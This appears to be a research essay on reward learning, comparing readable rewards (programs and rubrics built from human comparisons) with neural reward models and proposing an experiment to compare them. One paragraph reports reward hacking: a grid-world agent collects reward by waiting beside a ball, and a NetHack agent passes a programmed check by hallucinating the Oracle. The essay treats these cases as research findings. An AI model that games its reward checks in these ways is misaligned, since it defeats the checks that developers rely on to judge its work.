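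With a rubric, a judge model produces the reward, and the same words can produce very different rewards in different judges. When Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the principles that GPT-4o had learned from reversed labels, it did no better than chance. A person who read only the principles would have predicted the same verdicts from both models. Anthropic's Claude models followed the principles better than GPT-3.5 Turbo but not as well as GPT-4o. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) gives a fixed positive reward to the output the judge prefers and a fixed negative reward to the other. A developer can read the criteria but can't tell from the reward whether the preferred output was slightly better or much better.

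A rubric still makes the judge easier to check, because a developer can test one criterion at a time. Xie and colleagues measure a criterion's *coverage*, the share of pairs on which it favours one answer, and its *precision*, the share of those pairs on which it is correct. If a criterion about factual accuracy favours one answer on 40 of 100 pairs and is correct on 30 of them, its coverage is 40% and its precision is 75%. They also remove each criterion in turn to see how much the judge's accuracy falls. These measurements can't show why the judge misapplied a criterion, but they can identify a useless or harmful one, which a developer can then rewrite without collecting new labels.

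Policies can exploit readable rewards too. *CDRRM* (2026) argues that training an opaque reward function invites reward hacking and that explicit criteria are more transparent. But the grid-world program from GRACE rewards an agent for waiting beside the ball, and the agent in NetHack passed a programmed check by hallucinating the Oracle. Reading the grid-world program helps a person find its loophole, but doesn't stop a policy from exploiting it.

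*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) warns that a fixed rubric may be incomplete or become obsolete as the policy changes during training. Its method compares the policy's latest answers and adds criteria for errors or good qualities that the rubric missed. This improved results by up to 8 percentage points over training with human-written rubrics alone. A readable reward, like a neural one, may therefore need new comparisons throughout training, in addition to the 70 pairs used to build the rubric.

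### An experiment that would decide the question

A fair test would give both kinds of reward the same task, the same labels and the same prior knowledge. Researchers could collect 10,000 human comparisons on a simulated robot task and another 10,000 on summaries. For each task, they would learn a readable reward from random subsets of 10, 100 and 1,000 comparisons, and from all 10,000. The reward would be code for the robot and a weighted rubric for the summaries. They would also train a neural reward model on each of the same sets, starting from the language model that wrote the code or rubric and including the same task description in its input. Testing a version of each reward made without labels would show how much of its performance comes from prior knowledge alone.

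The researchers would then train policies on every reward and have new people judge the results, since accuracy on held-out pairs is a poor guide to the quality of a policy. Repeating the robot test with demonstrations would measure the effect of the data type separately. The researchers would also need to record people's time, computation and calls to language models. Some labels should follow preferences that a language model couldn't guess, like the one for lemon ice cream, because otherwise a readable reward could do well without learning anything from the labels.

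*C2* comes closest to this design because it includes a reward model trained on the same 5,000 pairs without rubrics. But both versions rely on a trained neural judge, so the experiment tests whether rubrics help such a judge, not whether a readable reward can replace it. The experiment also uses only one dataset size, so it can't show how many labels either version needs to reach a given accuracy.

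If the readable reward produced equally good policies with fewer labels in the full experiment, its readable form would be reducing the amount of data needed. If the neural reward model did just as well once it had the same starting knowledge, most of the savings reported so far would come from pretraining. The readable reward might also do better with 10 or 100 labels but worse with 10,000, because a short program or rubric can't represent every exception in a large dataset. The better choice would then depend on how many labels a developer could afford.
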